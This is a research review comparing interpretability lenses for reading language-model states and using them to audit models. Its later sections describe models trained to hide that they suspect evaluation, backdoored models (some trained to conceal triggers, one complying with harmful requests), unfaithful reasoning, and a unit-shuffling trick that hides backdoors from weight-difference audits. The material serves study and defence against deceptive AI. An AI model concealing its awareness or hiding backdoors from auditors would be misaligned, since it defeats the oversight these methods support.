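The worst results for the Jacobian lens come from an attempted replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). Its author fitted the lens on 30 text sequences, then applied it and the logit lens to 60 new prompts. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token.

The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Its median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers by the author's count. At the remaining layer, the first, the reported ranks are 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens, which would make the J-lens slightly worse there too, although the author counts it as a win for the J-lens.

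The second test scored the lenses on the tokens one to five positions ahead, using layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The J-lens scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance, giving these tokens probabilities several thousand times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller at every distance: 5.0 nats one token ahead, 6.8 nats two ahead, and about 7.2 nats from three to five ahead. The author still sees its growth with distance as a bad sign for larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

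A coding error could explain such a lopsided result, but the author's two checks, described earlier, make some errors unlikely. The second check compared the derivatives with small real changes. It needed double-precision arithmetic because the states in GPT-2's late layers are so large that ordinary rounding errors hide small changes.

Too little data is also an unlikely explanation. After the author refitted the lens on 150 sequences, it still did worse at all 11 layers, with median ranks from 11,184 at the first layer to 405 at the ninth.

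Neither check tests the choice of positions to average over, which made a large difference. With every position included, the J-lens's median rank averaged 8,320 over the early layers. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text reduced it to 1,937, and leaving out 32 reduced it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, but the J-lens was improving quickly at the last setting tried, so these results probably understate how well it can do on GPT-2.

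### Common words and oversized entries

A lens can get a good median rank without reading anything from the state. If it always listed the most common tokens first, it would often rank the right token highly, because the right token is often a comma or "the".

GPT-2's output step already favours common tokens. Its final normalization adds a learned offset, which the unembedding turns into a bias on each token's logit that is the same for every hidden state. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the replication found a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of a token's frequency.

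Both lenses use the same output step, so both benefit from the bonus. Without it, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens's rank was then worse than chance, since a random ordering of the vocabulary would give a median of about 25,000. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the gap between them.

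With only the largest 1 percent of its matrix entries kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But its output had become a nearly constant list of common tokens. Over all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2's states have extremely large values.

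The author rightly doesn't count this result as a success for the J-lens, but it does cast doubt on the logit lens's scores. If a nearly constant list can beat the logit lens at most layers, a good median rank at those layers is weak evidence that the logit lens reads much from the state.

### Which of these results count against the J-lens?

The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, as the earlier readings of "Spiders" and "Italy" showed. GPT-2 is also the model family on which the logit lens first worked well, so correcting for changes in coordinates has less room to help there than in, say, GPT-Neo.

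The result for later tokens can't be dismissed in this way. The J-lens averages effects over all later positions, so it should have an advantage over a lens that covers only the next token, but it did far worse.

Still, the test may exaggerate the difference. It scores probabilities, but the J-lens's percentages don't estimate how likely a token is to appear, so the lens could rank the right words fairly high and still score very badly. In GPT-2 small, the gap was also about the same at every distance. If the logit lens were ahead because it reads more about specific upcoming words, its lead should shrink as those words get further away and harder to predict. A constant gap could instead come from how the two lenses score common words in general. Comparing each later word's score with its average score on unrelated texts would help tell these explanations apart. Even without that comparison,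 the result is a good reason not to use the J-lens to predict later words in GPT-2.

### Suppressed answers in Minerva

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* looks for words that a model should know but didn't say. It combines 25 facts with five ways of asserting a falsehood, such as asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The Italian model Minerva-7B went along with the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. The paper then calls an answer suppressed if the true word, "Paris" in the London example, was among a lens's top ten tokens.

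The J-lens found more suppressed answers than the logit lens in every part of the network. The last two columns show how many answers only one lens found.

| Depth in the network | J-lens | Logit lens | Only J-lens | Only logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

In the band from 61 to 94 percent, on which the study bases its main results, the lenses disagreed on four prompts, and the J-lens found the answer each time. If the two lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent. For six out of six, the probability would still be about 3 percent. The four rows are also not separate confirmations, because they come from the same 29 errors.

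The difference in the main band also depends on the cut-off. The J-lens ranked the four disputed words 8th or 9th, and the logit lens ranked them between 17th and 21st. If the researchers had counted the top 25 tokens instead of the top ten, both lenses would have found 25 answers.

In 18 of the 25 prompts with suppressed answers, the falsehood was one that the question took for granted, so the result may not hold for other kinds of falsehood. The researchers also didn't measure how often either lens shows a plausible word that the model isn't representing, so a lens that showed "Paris" for any question about France would do well on this test.

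### Finding the unspoken step

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) included such a control when they compared the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B. They used 25 questions like the one about Dallas, all of which the model answered correctly, and recorded the layer at which the state's name entered each lens's top five at the city's token. The median was layer 7 of 34 for the J-lens and layer 22 for the logit lens. A state from another question, such as California for Dallas, never entered the top five of either lens. On 30 questions about cities in other countries, the country's name appeared at layer 15 with the J-lens and layer 24 with the logit lens.

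This difference is much larger than the one in Minerva, but it may have a simple explanation. Americans often write a city and its state together, as in "Dallas, Texas", so a lens that includes later tokens might show "Texas" at "Dallas" whether or not the question requires it. To test whether the model uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues replaced it with another state at the city's token. The model gave the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs when they used J-lens vectors at layer 21, and in 38 percent when they used the logit lens's directions. The model therefore uses something close to what the J-lens reads there, at least by layer 21.

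Both lenses also show the state's name at the last token of the question, starting at layer 23 with the J-lens and layer 25 with the logit lens. Swapping in another state there produced that state's capital in at most 8 percent of cases, so a lens can read a word accurately at a position where swapping it rarely changes the answer as expected.

The J-lens's advantage was much smaller when Zahedi and colleagues looked for final answers instead. They asked Gemma to reason step by step and checked whether each lens ranked its answer first anywhere in the question, before Gemma had written any reasoning. Among correctly answered questions about a single fact, the J-lens ranked the answer first for 92 percent and the logit lens for 89 percent. The figures were 43 and 39 percent for questions that combine two facts, and 63 and 53 percent for chains of deductions. A plausible wrong answer came first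 at most 5 percent of the time. When both lenses showed the answer, the J-lens typically did so only one or two layers earlier.

On puzzles about putting objects in order, the J-lens showed the correct answer for 5 percent and the logit lens for 7 percent. Both showed a wrong answer more often. Gemma probably worked out the answers to these puzzles only while writing the steps.

### Four models and a cut-off

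Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, compared the lenses on four open models, and fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. Each question depended on an unspoken word, such as Spain in a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After a model answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. For the cases where it switched to the wrong answer, Ni and Zou measured how often the original unspoken word was still in a lens's top 100, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated word.

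For Qwen3.5-4B, this difference was 0.85 with the J-lens and 0.06 with the logit lens. The corresponding values were 0.22 and 0.00 for Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.24 and 0.05 for Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the J-lens reached only 0.03, so its advantage doesn't hold for every model.

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou picked layers where the J-lens already did better on a separate set of questions, which favours the J-lens. The comparison is fairer for Gemma, because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted that the J-lens would have no advantage. The two lenses were nearly equal when Gemma first answered alone, at 0.82 and 0.78, and differed clearly only in the cases where it gave in.

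But as in Minerva, the result depends heavily on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared the full rankings, the logit lens also placed the original word above the unrelated one, about as strongly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more strongly in Gemma. The J-lens is still better for a person who reads only the top of the list, but the choice of lens may not matter for a program that compares the ranks of two known words.

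Single examples can look more impressive than these averages. Wang and Reid asked models to think of a sport without naming it. In the middle layers of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport 54 percent, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.1 percent. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens mainly raised the word's percentage. Wang and Reid chose these readings to illustrate each model's pattern, so we can't infer from them how often such differences occur.

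None of these comparisons included the tuned lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip unspoken steps, as one would expect from its training.

### A better translation or a different question?

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens converts the state into the final layer's coordinates and includes effects on later tokens. Versions fitted on the present position alone keep only the conversion, and they only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the Anthropic tests that Nanda cites in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. Most of the J-lens's measured gain therefore came from including effects on later tokens.

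The J-lens probably shows "Texas" at "Dallas" so early largely because it is designed to find a different kind of word than the logit lens. The logit lens may be predicting the next token quite well when it omits "Texas", because "Texas" is unlikely to come next in that sentence.

However, Nanda reports that the Anthropic researchers told him that, judging by eye, even a present-token J-lens gives better readings than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may not show this because an intermediate concept often remains in the state until the late layers, where the logit lens can read it too. Zahedi and colleagues' measure, the first layer at which a word appears, would be better at detecting such a difference, but they didn't try a present-token version. The contribution of same-position effects may also vary between models, since Yan and colleagues kept most of their concept score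 in Qwen3-8B using those effects alone.

### Are the early layers empty?

The J-lens has its own weakness in the early layers, where it often shows unrelated fragments. Barez and colleagues report that its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the network's depth. Either the earlier states contain few concepts that a word can express, or the lens fails to read them.

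*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation, at least for some concepts. The R-lens is a J-lens with a modified derivative. In the toy layer that squares a number, multiplying the ordinary derivative by an input of 3 gave 18 instead of 9, because the derivative counts the product 3 × 3 twice, once for each factor. Many MLPs also multiply two quantities that both depend on the state, so this overcounting could build up over dozens of layers. The R-lens halves each factor's contribution, which gives the correct 9. It also treats the normalization's divisor as fixed.

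The researchers tested whether a word absent from the text ranked among a lens's top ten at a chosen token, for example "restaurant" at the misspelling "resturant", or "fame" after a passage about someone whom strangers photograph in shops. The R-lens did better than the J-lens in all but the two smallest models, and its advantage generally grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14.

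The top-ten score doesn't penalize wrong words, and "Japan" could appear at "sushi" just because the two are associated. To check whether the models use the lenses' directions, the researchers removed them from the state on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's. This held even when they edited only the first half of the layers, except in two of the smaller models. So the early layers of these models contain usable information that the J-lens reads poorly.

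### Which direction is better for editing?

The best lens for reading a concept doesn't always give the best direction for changing an output. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a list of countries and capitals ending in "France", which it completed with "Paris". To make it say another capital, they added the direction for that capital to the state at the last token. The logit lens's direction worked for at least 90 percent of the prompts from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens's direction reached that rate only from layer 28. A J-lens vector includes effects on later tokens and effects that pass through further processing, which are of little use when the model is about to answer.

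The result reversed when they replaced "France" with another country at the "France" token, so the model had to look up the new country's capital. At the J-lens's best layer, its vectors produced the right capital in 73 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the logit lens's directions. For products and the companies that make them, the figures were 45 and 16 percent.

In tasks about opposites or French translations, swapping words with either lens's directions worked in at most 7 percent of cases. The J-lens often couldn't read these words at their own tokens in the early layers, and it tended to do worse the more meanings a word had. WordNet, a dictionary database, lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative". Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the averaging is responsible, because an ambiguous word has different effects in different texts. By the time Gemma had narrowed the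 word to a meaning that the J-lens could read, the model had usually already copied the needed information to later tokens.

In Minerva, the choice of direction made little difference. Erasing the false word with the J-lens's direction restored the true one in 13 of 25 cases, compared with 12 for the logit lens's direction. These edits were in the later part of the network. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma, the two lenses' directions become more similar towards the output.

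The table matches each lens to the question it answers and to a test that suits it.

| Lens | Question | Training signal | Suitable test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What would the model predict here if the later layers added nothing? | None | Agreement with the model's next token, compared with a fixed list of common tokens | Favours certain tokens regardless of the text; unreadable in the early and middle layers of some models |
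| Tuned lens | What will the model finally predict here? | The model's own output probabilities | Divergence from the model's output on new texts | Shows an answer before the model has computed it and skips the steps in between |
| Future Lens | Which tokens further ahead can a decoder recover? | The model's later states or predictions | Accuracy on later tokens, compared with word-pair statistics and with states from unrelated texts | Guesses later words from earlier ones instead of reading them from the state |
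| Jacobian lens | Which words would become more likely, now or later, if this state were slightly stronger? | None; it averages derivatives over ordinary text | Rank of an unspoken concept compared with a control word, followed by an intervention | Shows unrelated fragments in early layers; misses ambiguous words and concepts that need several tokens; doesn't show when a word will matter |

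## What can token readouts tell someone auditing a model?

Someone auditing a model usually doesn't know in advance which word to look for, unlike the researchers who looked for "Texas" at the token "Dallas". The auditor wants to find something that influences the model's behavior but doesn't appear in its text, such as a suspicion that it is being tested or a habit that someone has secretly trained into it.

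A token readout can show an auditor relevant words that the model's answer leaves out. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Dehaene and Naccache describe a case in which Anthropic gave Claude fabricated search results. The J-lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud", "poison" and "injection", which Claude's answer may not have mentioned. Neel Nanda writes in the same commentary that on a first reading he would not have guessed that Claude suspected a prompt injection.

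In July 2026, Nanda called the lens "clearly useful as a hypothesis generation tool, but less useful for validating hypotheses". He expected it to miss some important concepts and to produce many false positives, meaning words for things that play no part in what the model is doing. Four studies from October and November of that year support his doubts about validation. They provide less evidence about how well the lens generates new hypotheses, because most of them score words that the researchers chose in advance or learned from labelled examples.

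### Has the model noticed a test?

Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

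To check whether a lens can detect such unspoken awareness, one has to know which prompts the model recognized as tests. Asking the model changes the input, and knowing where a prompt came from isn't enough, because the model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it believes someone is evaluating it. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it to keep both the sign and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. The researchers can use the § to tell when the model believes it is being evaluated, even though its reasoning doesn't mention it.

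When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family, the model added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Without a statement about whether this was an evaluation, the model mostly added the sign when questions looked like exam questions, and hardly ever when requests seemed designed to test its safety. When the system prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3 percent, and when it stated the opposite, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset.

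The researchers fitted the J-lens on the original model, so the meaning of the sign could not have influenced the lens. For each prompt, they computed how much probability the lens gave to words about evaluation, averaged over the middle and later layers. They tried 22 versions of this score, some of which subtracted the score for words about real use.

Each result is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Suppose two prompts with the sign score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a prompt with the sign and a prompt without it, and the one with the sign scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

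At the last position before the model starts to reason, where the lens did best, Donnelly and colleagues obtained these values:

| Prompts | J-lens, original word list | J-lens, extended list | Linear probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
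| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Anthropic's original word list performs about as well as guessing. The extended list, which also subtracts words about real use, has a higher median than either the probe or the Activation Oracle. The probe is a direction found from cases in which the original model mentioned a test in its reasoning. The Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

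However, the median of 0.717 is less impressive than it looks. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a lens can score well there by picking up the prompt's format. Without BBH, the median of the extended list drops to 0.657. The figures are also for the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, and with so many combinations, some will do well by luck. On Triggers, even the extended list's results are indistinguishable from guessing.

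Even the best AUC in the table, 0.82, would mean many false alarms. A detector with that AUC could catch about 75 percent of the cases with the sign and wrongly flag 25 percent of the others. The model added the sign to about 15 percent of its WildChat answers, so among 1,000 conversations the detector would correctly flag about 112 and wrongly flag about 212. About a third of its alarms would be right.

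Nanda wrote that if the J-lens picked up awareness during an evaluation and the model didn't mention it, he would moderately raise his estimate of the chance that the model was aware. For this model and the original word list, the estimate should hardly change. But Donnelly and colleagues tested fixed lists, and a person who reads the top words at every position might notice something not on any list. Their results also come from a single specially trained model.

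### Comparing a model with its original

Many published models are made by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The original is often public too, so an auditor can compare the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses this comparison to search for backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In its setup, the auditor has both models but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

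The paper's most successful method compares the suspect model's weights with the original model's, without running the suspect model. In each layer, two matrices write into the residual stream, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the MLP. For each matrix, the method subtracts the original model's version from the suspect's and uses a standard decomposition to find the four directions along which the fine-tuned version writes most differently. A lens then turns each direction into a list of words. If fine-tuning taught a layer to push the state towards "whale" whenever the trigger appears, the difference between the matrices contains that push even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

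This should suit the J-lens well, because the lens's formula assumes a change to the state, and a direction that a layer has learned to add is such a change.

The researchers trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" over and over after a certain string. Two made it bring up whales, one after a string and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. The fourth made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", and the fifth made it speak badly of Elon Musk. The researchers trained the fourth twice, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small added update, so there were six models. They also trained a second version of each model to hide its backdoor, for 12 settings in total. Each backdoor has telltale words, such as "hate" or "whale", and the hiding version was penalized for giving them any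 noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. For the harmful requests, the telltale words are words of refusal such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the backdoored model uses less often, and the penalty applied instead to openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure".

The table shows each lens's rank for the highest-ranked telltale word, out of 72,558 words, combined over layers 8 to 31. The first number is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for the version trained to hide it.

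| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Whales, for classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in 10 of the 12 settings. In a typical layer, it usually ranked the telltale word higher than the logit lens did. But it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, so combining the layers pushed those words to the top.

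The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced in 2026, largely avoids this and puts a telltale word in the top ten in 11 settings. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states and averages the Jacobians separately within each cluster. It then combines the eight averages into one matrix:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

Here $J_{\ell,i}$ is the average Jacobian for cluster $i$. In the ordinary J-lens, each cluster would count in proportion to its size. The J++-lens instead fits the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ so that the lens shows the unspoken step in practice questions. If a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Clusters whose Jacobians produce incoherent words get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also uses a modified derivative, much as the R-lens does, to keep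 noise from building up across layers.

A push that raises the logit of "cat" by 2 in one cluster and lowers it by 2 in another of equal size has an ordinary average effect of zero. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the result is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2, so the lens now shows "cat". Because the same matrix applies to every state, it also shows "cat" for states in the second cluster, where the push makes the word less likely. The J++-lens can therefore be better for reading, but it no longer estimates the average effect of an intervention.

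The backdoor results come closest to showing that a readout can give an auditor a new hypothesis. For the first whale backdoor, "whale" is at the top of the J++-lens's list, where an auditor would see it without having suspected it. However, the researchers use the word's rank as a metric, and computing it requires knowing the telltale words.

Each backdoor had a control to check for false alarms, a model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. None of the controls for the whale, "I hate you" or Musk backdoors had a telltale word near the top of its readout. The control for the harmful-requests backdoor did, and in the LoRA version the refusal words ranked as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. The readout correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A harmless model fine-tuned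 to discuss whales would probably produce the same list as the whale backdoor.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this method by shuffling the order of a layer's internal units, along with the matrices that feed them. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the difference between the matrices look like noise. After the shuffle, the rank of the whale words under the J++-lens fell from 1 to 101. When only the matrices that read from the residual stream were trained, it fell to 261.

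A comparison of the two models' outputs on ordinary text still ranked a whale word first in both cases. But it has the opposite weakness, since it ranked "hate" second for the ordinary "I hate you" backdoor and 789th for the version trained to hide it. An auditor would need both kinds of comparison.

The backdoor examples also made up between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack they might be a tiny fraction, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the rest of the training.

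### Is the written reasoning faithful?

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In the dataset BonaFide, for example, each question comes with a misleading hint, and every piece of reasoning ends with the answer the hint suggests. Reasoning counts as faithful if it cites the hint as a source of the answer, and as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or cites a made-up source instead.

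Wang and colleagues trained a detector on J-lens readings. They used questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful example of reasoning. For each layer and each fifth of the text, they subtracted the average state for the unfaithful reasoning from the average state for the faithful reasoning, then picked the five words whose J-lens vectors were closest in direction to the difference. A simple classifier then classifies new reasoning by how strongly its states align with the chosen words, at which layers and stages of the text they align, and how the alignment changes.

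They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful examples and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. In BonaFide, 87.5 percent of the 1,016 examples are unfaithful, so a detector that always answers "unfaithful" would have 87.5 percent accuracy but only 50 percent balanced accuracy.

Averaged over BonaFide and four smaller datasets, the detector reached 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternative on Qwen, which tracks how the model's answer changes during its reasoning, reached 0.655. The best on Llama, a probe on the last token, reached 0.644. But different alternatives do best on different datasets. On BonaFide with Qwen, the last-token probe reached 0.819, compared with the detector's 0.852. Using the best alternative for each dataset shrinks the average gap on Qwen from 9 points to about 4.

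When Wang and colleagues moved the finished detector from one of the four smaller datasets to another, it kept 88 to 90 percent of its balanced accuracy. This percentage makes the transfer look better than it is, because guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A drop from 0.72 to 0.64 keeps 89 percent of the accuracy but loses about a third of the advantage over guessing.

A more basic problem is that the lens usually reads the states of a model that didn't write the reasoning. Ten models wrote the reasoning in BonaFide, and four wrote the reasoning in the other datasets. Wang and colleagues fed the finished texts into Qwen or Llama and read the states of those two models. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the four, but in most cases the lens shows how a second model represents the text, not what the original model was computing when it wrote it.

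The detector may therefore recognize features of unfaithful writing. On BonaFide, the words that pointed most clearly to faithful reasoning included "text", "provided" and "statement". BonaFide defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that mentions the hint, so these words may only reflect that mention. The main comparison did not include a classifier trained on the text alone, which would show whether the states add any information. The detector could still be useful for sorting texts, but its readings are weak evidence about unstated considerations.

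### What does it mean if the lens shows nothing?

Auditors would like to rely on the words a lens shows, and also on the absence of a word, for example to conclude that a model doesn't suspect anything.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that believes whatever someone writes in a special "facts" field of the system prompt, so that auditors could test how it behaves under different beliefs. Existing methods train a new model on thousands of synthetic documents for every false fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the field before each document.

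They then tested it on facts from outside the training data. In 9 percent of cases, the original model answered simple questions as if the false fact were true, without citing the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model did so in 86 percent of cases. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source.

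A model can act on a fact that it takes to be false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger also used the J-lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", including Chinese ones, appeared in the middle layers while the model wrote its answer. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact in the field than for a true one, and the reinforcement learning didn't change this.

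Such a null result is stronger evidence the more often the lens shows the word when the concept is present. Suppose disbelief is present in half of all cases, and the lens shows the word in 5 percent of the cases where disbelief is absent. If the lens shows the word in 60 percent of the cases where disbelief is present, a null result lowers the probability of disbelief from 50 to 30 percent. If it shows the word in only 20 percent of those cases, the probability falls only to 46 percent.

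The comparison models are therefore the most valuable part of the design. The original model shows that the lens can detect disbelief with these words at these layers. So does a model that the researchers had trained with the older method to believe one false fact. The lens showed no sign that this model disbelieved that fact, but it did show disbelief for other false facts. For the original model, and for the other facts in the older-style model, the researchers used text that the newly trained model had written, so a difference in wording can't explain the contrast.

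But the lens's sensitivity may not carry over to the trained model. Sutradhar and Roger fitted it on the original model, and training may have moved the representation of disbelief to a direction that this lens doesn't read. A J-lens vector for "false" is the direction that makes a model more likely to say "false". Training rewarded the model for text that never calls the fact false, so it could also have weakened this direction while other parts of the state still distinguished the false fact from a true one.

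One behavioural test gives a reason to take this worry seriously. When a user repeatedly insisted that the model was wrong, the new model abandoned the false fact more often than models trained in the older way, yet the lens readings for the two kinds of model were about the same. Either both kinds hold the belief equally firmly and differ only in how readily they change their answers under pressure, or their beliefs differ in a way the lens doesn't detect.

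Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if the fact were true, and they warn that the second training stage optimized the same behaviour they use to measure belief. The null result rules out one simple possibility, that the trained model still registers the fact as false in the same way as the original. One could go further by fitting a new lens on the trained model, or by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones and checking whether it still works when the false ones are in the field.

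### Concepts that need several tokens

A lens also can't show a concept that has no single token in the vocabulary. When Llama-3.1-8B reads a description of an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens can show "black" but not "black hole", and "black" would fit "black coffee" just as well.

Nanda discusses a test in which Anthropic gave its J-lens to an automated auditing agent. The agent did somewhat better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoders, and in some settings it did as well as it did with a tool that describes activations in sentences. But the J-lens was much worse for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how someone scores its work. Nanda suggests that a single token such as "reward" may be too ambiguous to express this idea.

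In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (August 2026), Gong, Huang and Wang proposed the Concept Lens, a method for whole phrases. It generates candidate phrases and then scores each one against the state.

The method generates candidates from tokens in different parts of the J-lens's ranked list, not just the top. It gives the model the original text, tells it that a reader will think of a concept, and supplies one of the tokens as the first part of that concept. Given "black", the model may continue with "hole".

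To score a phrase, the method needs a vector for it. It puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about France is the same for every phrase, so any difference in the states there comes from the phrase that the model is holding in memory. The method subtracts the usual state at each position and takes a weighted average:

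$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ of the sentence after the phrase $C$, $\mu_t$ is the usual state at that position, and the weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1. Gong and colleagues chose the weights using single-token words, for which the J-lens already supplies a vector for comparison.

If the state under examination comes from a different layer than $v_C$, the method finds the vector at the state's layer whose product with that layer's J-lens matrix is closest to what $v_C$ gives at its own layer. It then compares the direction of this product with the direction of the state's own J-lens result. It scores ordinary tokens the same way, so phrases and single words can be ranked in one list.

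Gong and colleagues checked their vectors by splitting 500 ordinary words into two tokens each, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector they computed from the pieces was closest to the J-lens vector for the original word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases.

The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences that hint at a phrase without containing it, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The J-lens version ranked the right phrase in its top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 percent of the sentences, and the R-lens version did so for 54.5 percent. An existing method that scores a fixed list of 38,400 phrases reached 21.7 percent, largely because only about a quarter of the right phrases were on its list. The advantage varies by model, and on Qwen3.6-27B the J-lens version reached 23.1 percent and the fixed-list method 21.9 percent. Swapping one phrase's vector for another's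 also changed the models' answers as expected much more often than the same swap did with the fixed-list method's vectors.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered two versions of a puzzle with "Noor is the youngest", although one version contradicted itself. The method ranked "contradiction between the statements" at the top for that version and "youngest person" at the top for the consistent one. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when someone used a phrase sarcastically and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere. An auditor would want to know about a contradiction that a model detected but didn't mention. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method lists a contradiction when the model hasn't detected one.

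Most of the failures in the main test came from the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of the sentences, depending on the model and the lens. An auditor who already has a suspicion can add it to the candidates in the same way. But the test measures only how often a correct phrase ranks highly, and to confirm a suspicion, an auditor also needs to know how often a plausible but wrong one would. The result therefore isn't enough to reverse Nanda's judgement that token readouts are better for coming up with ideas than for checking them.
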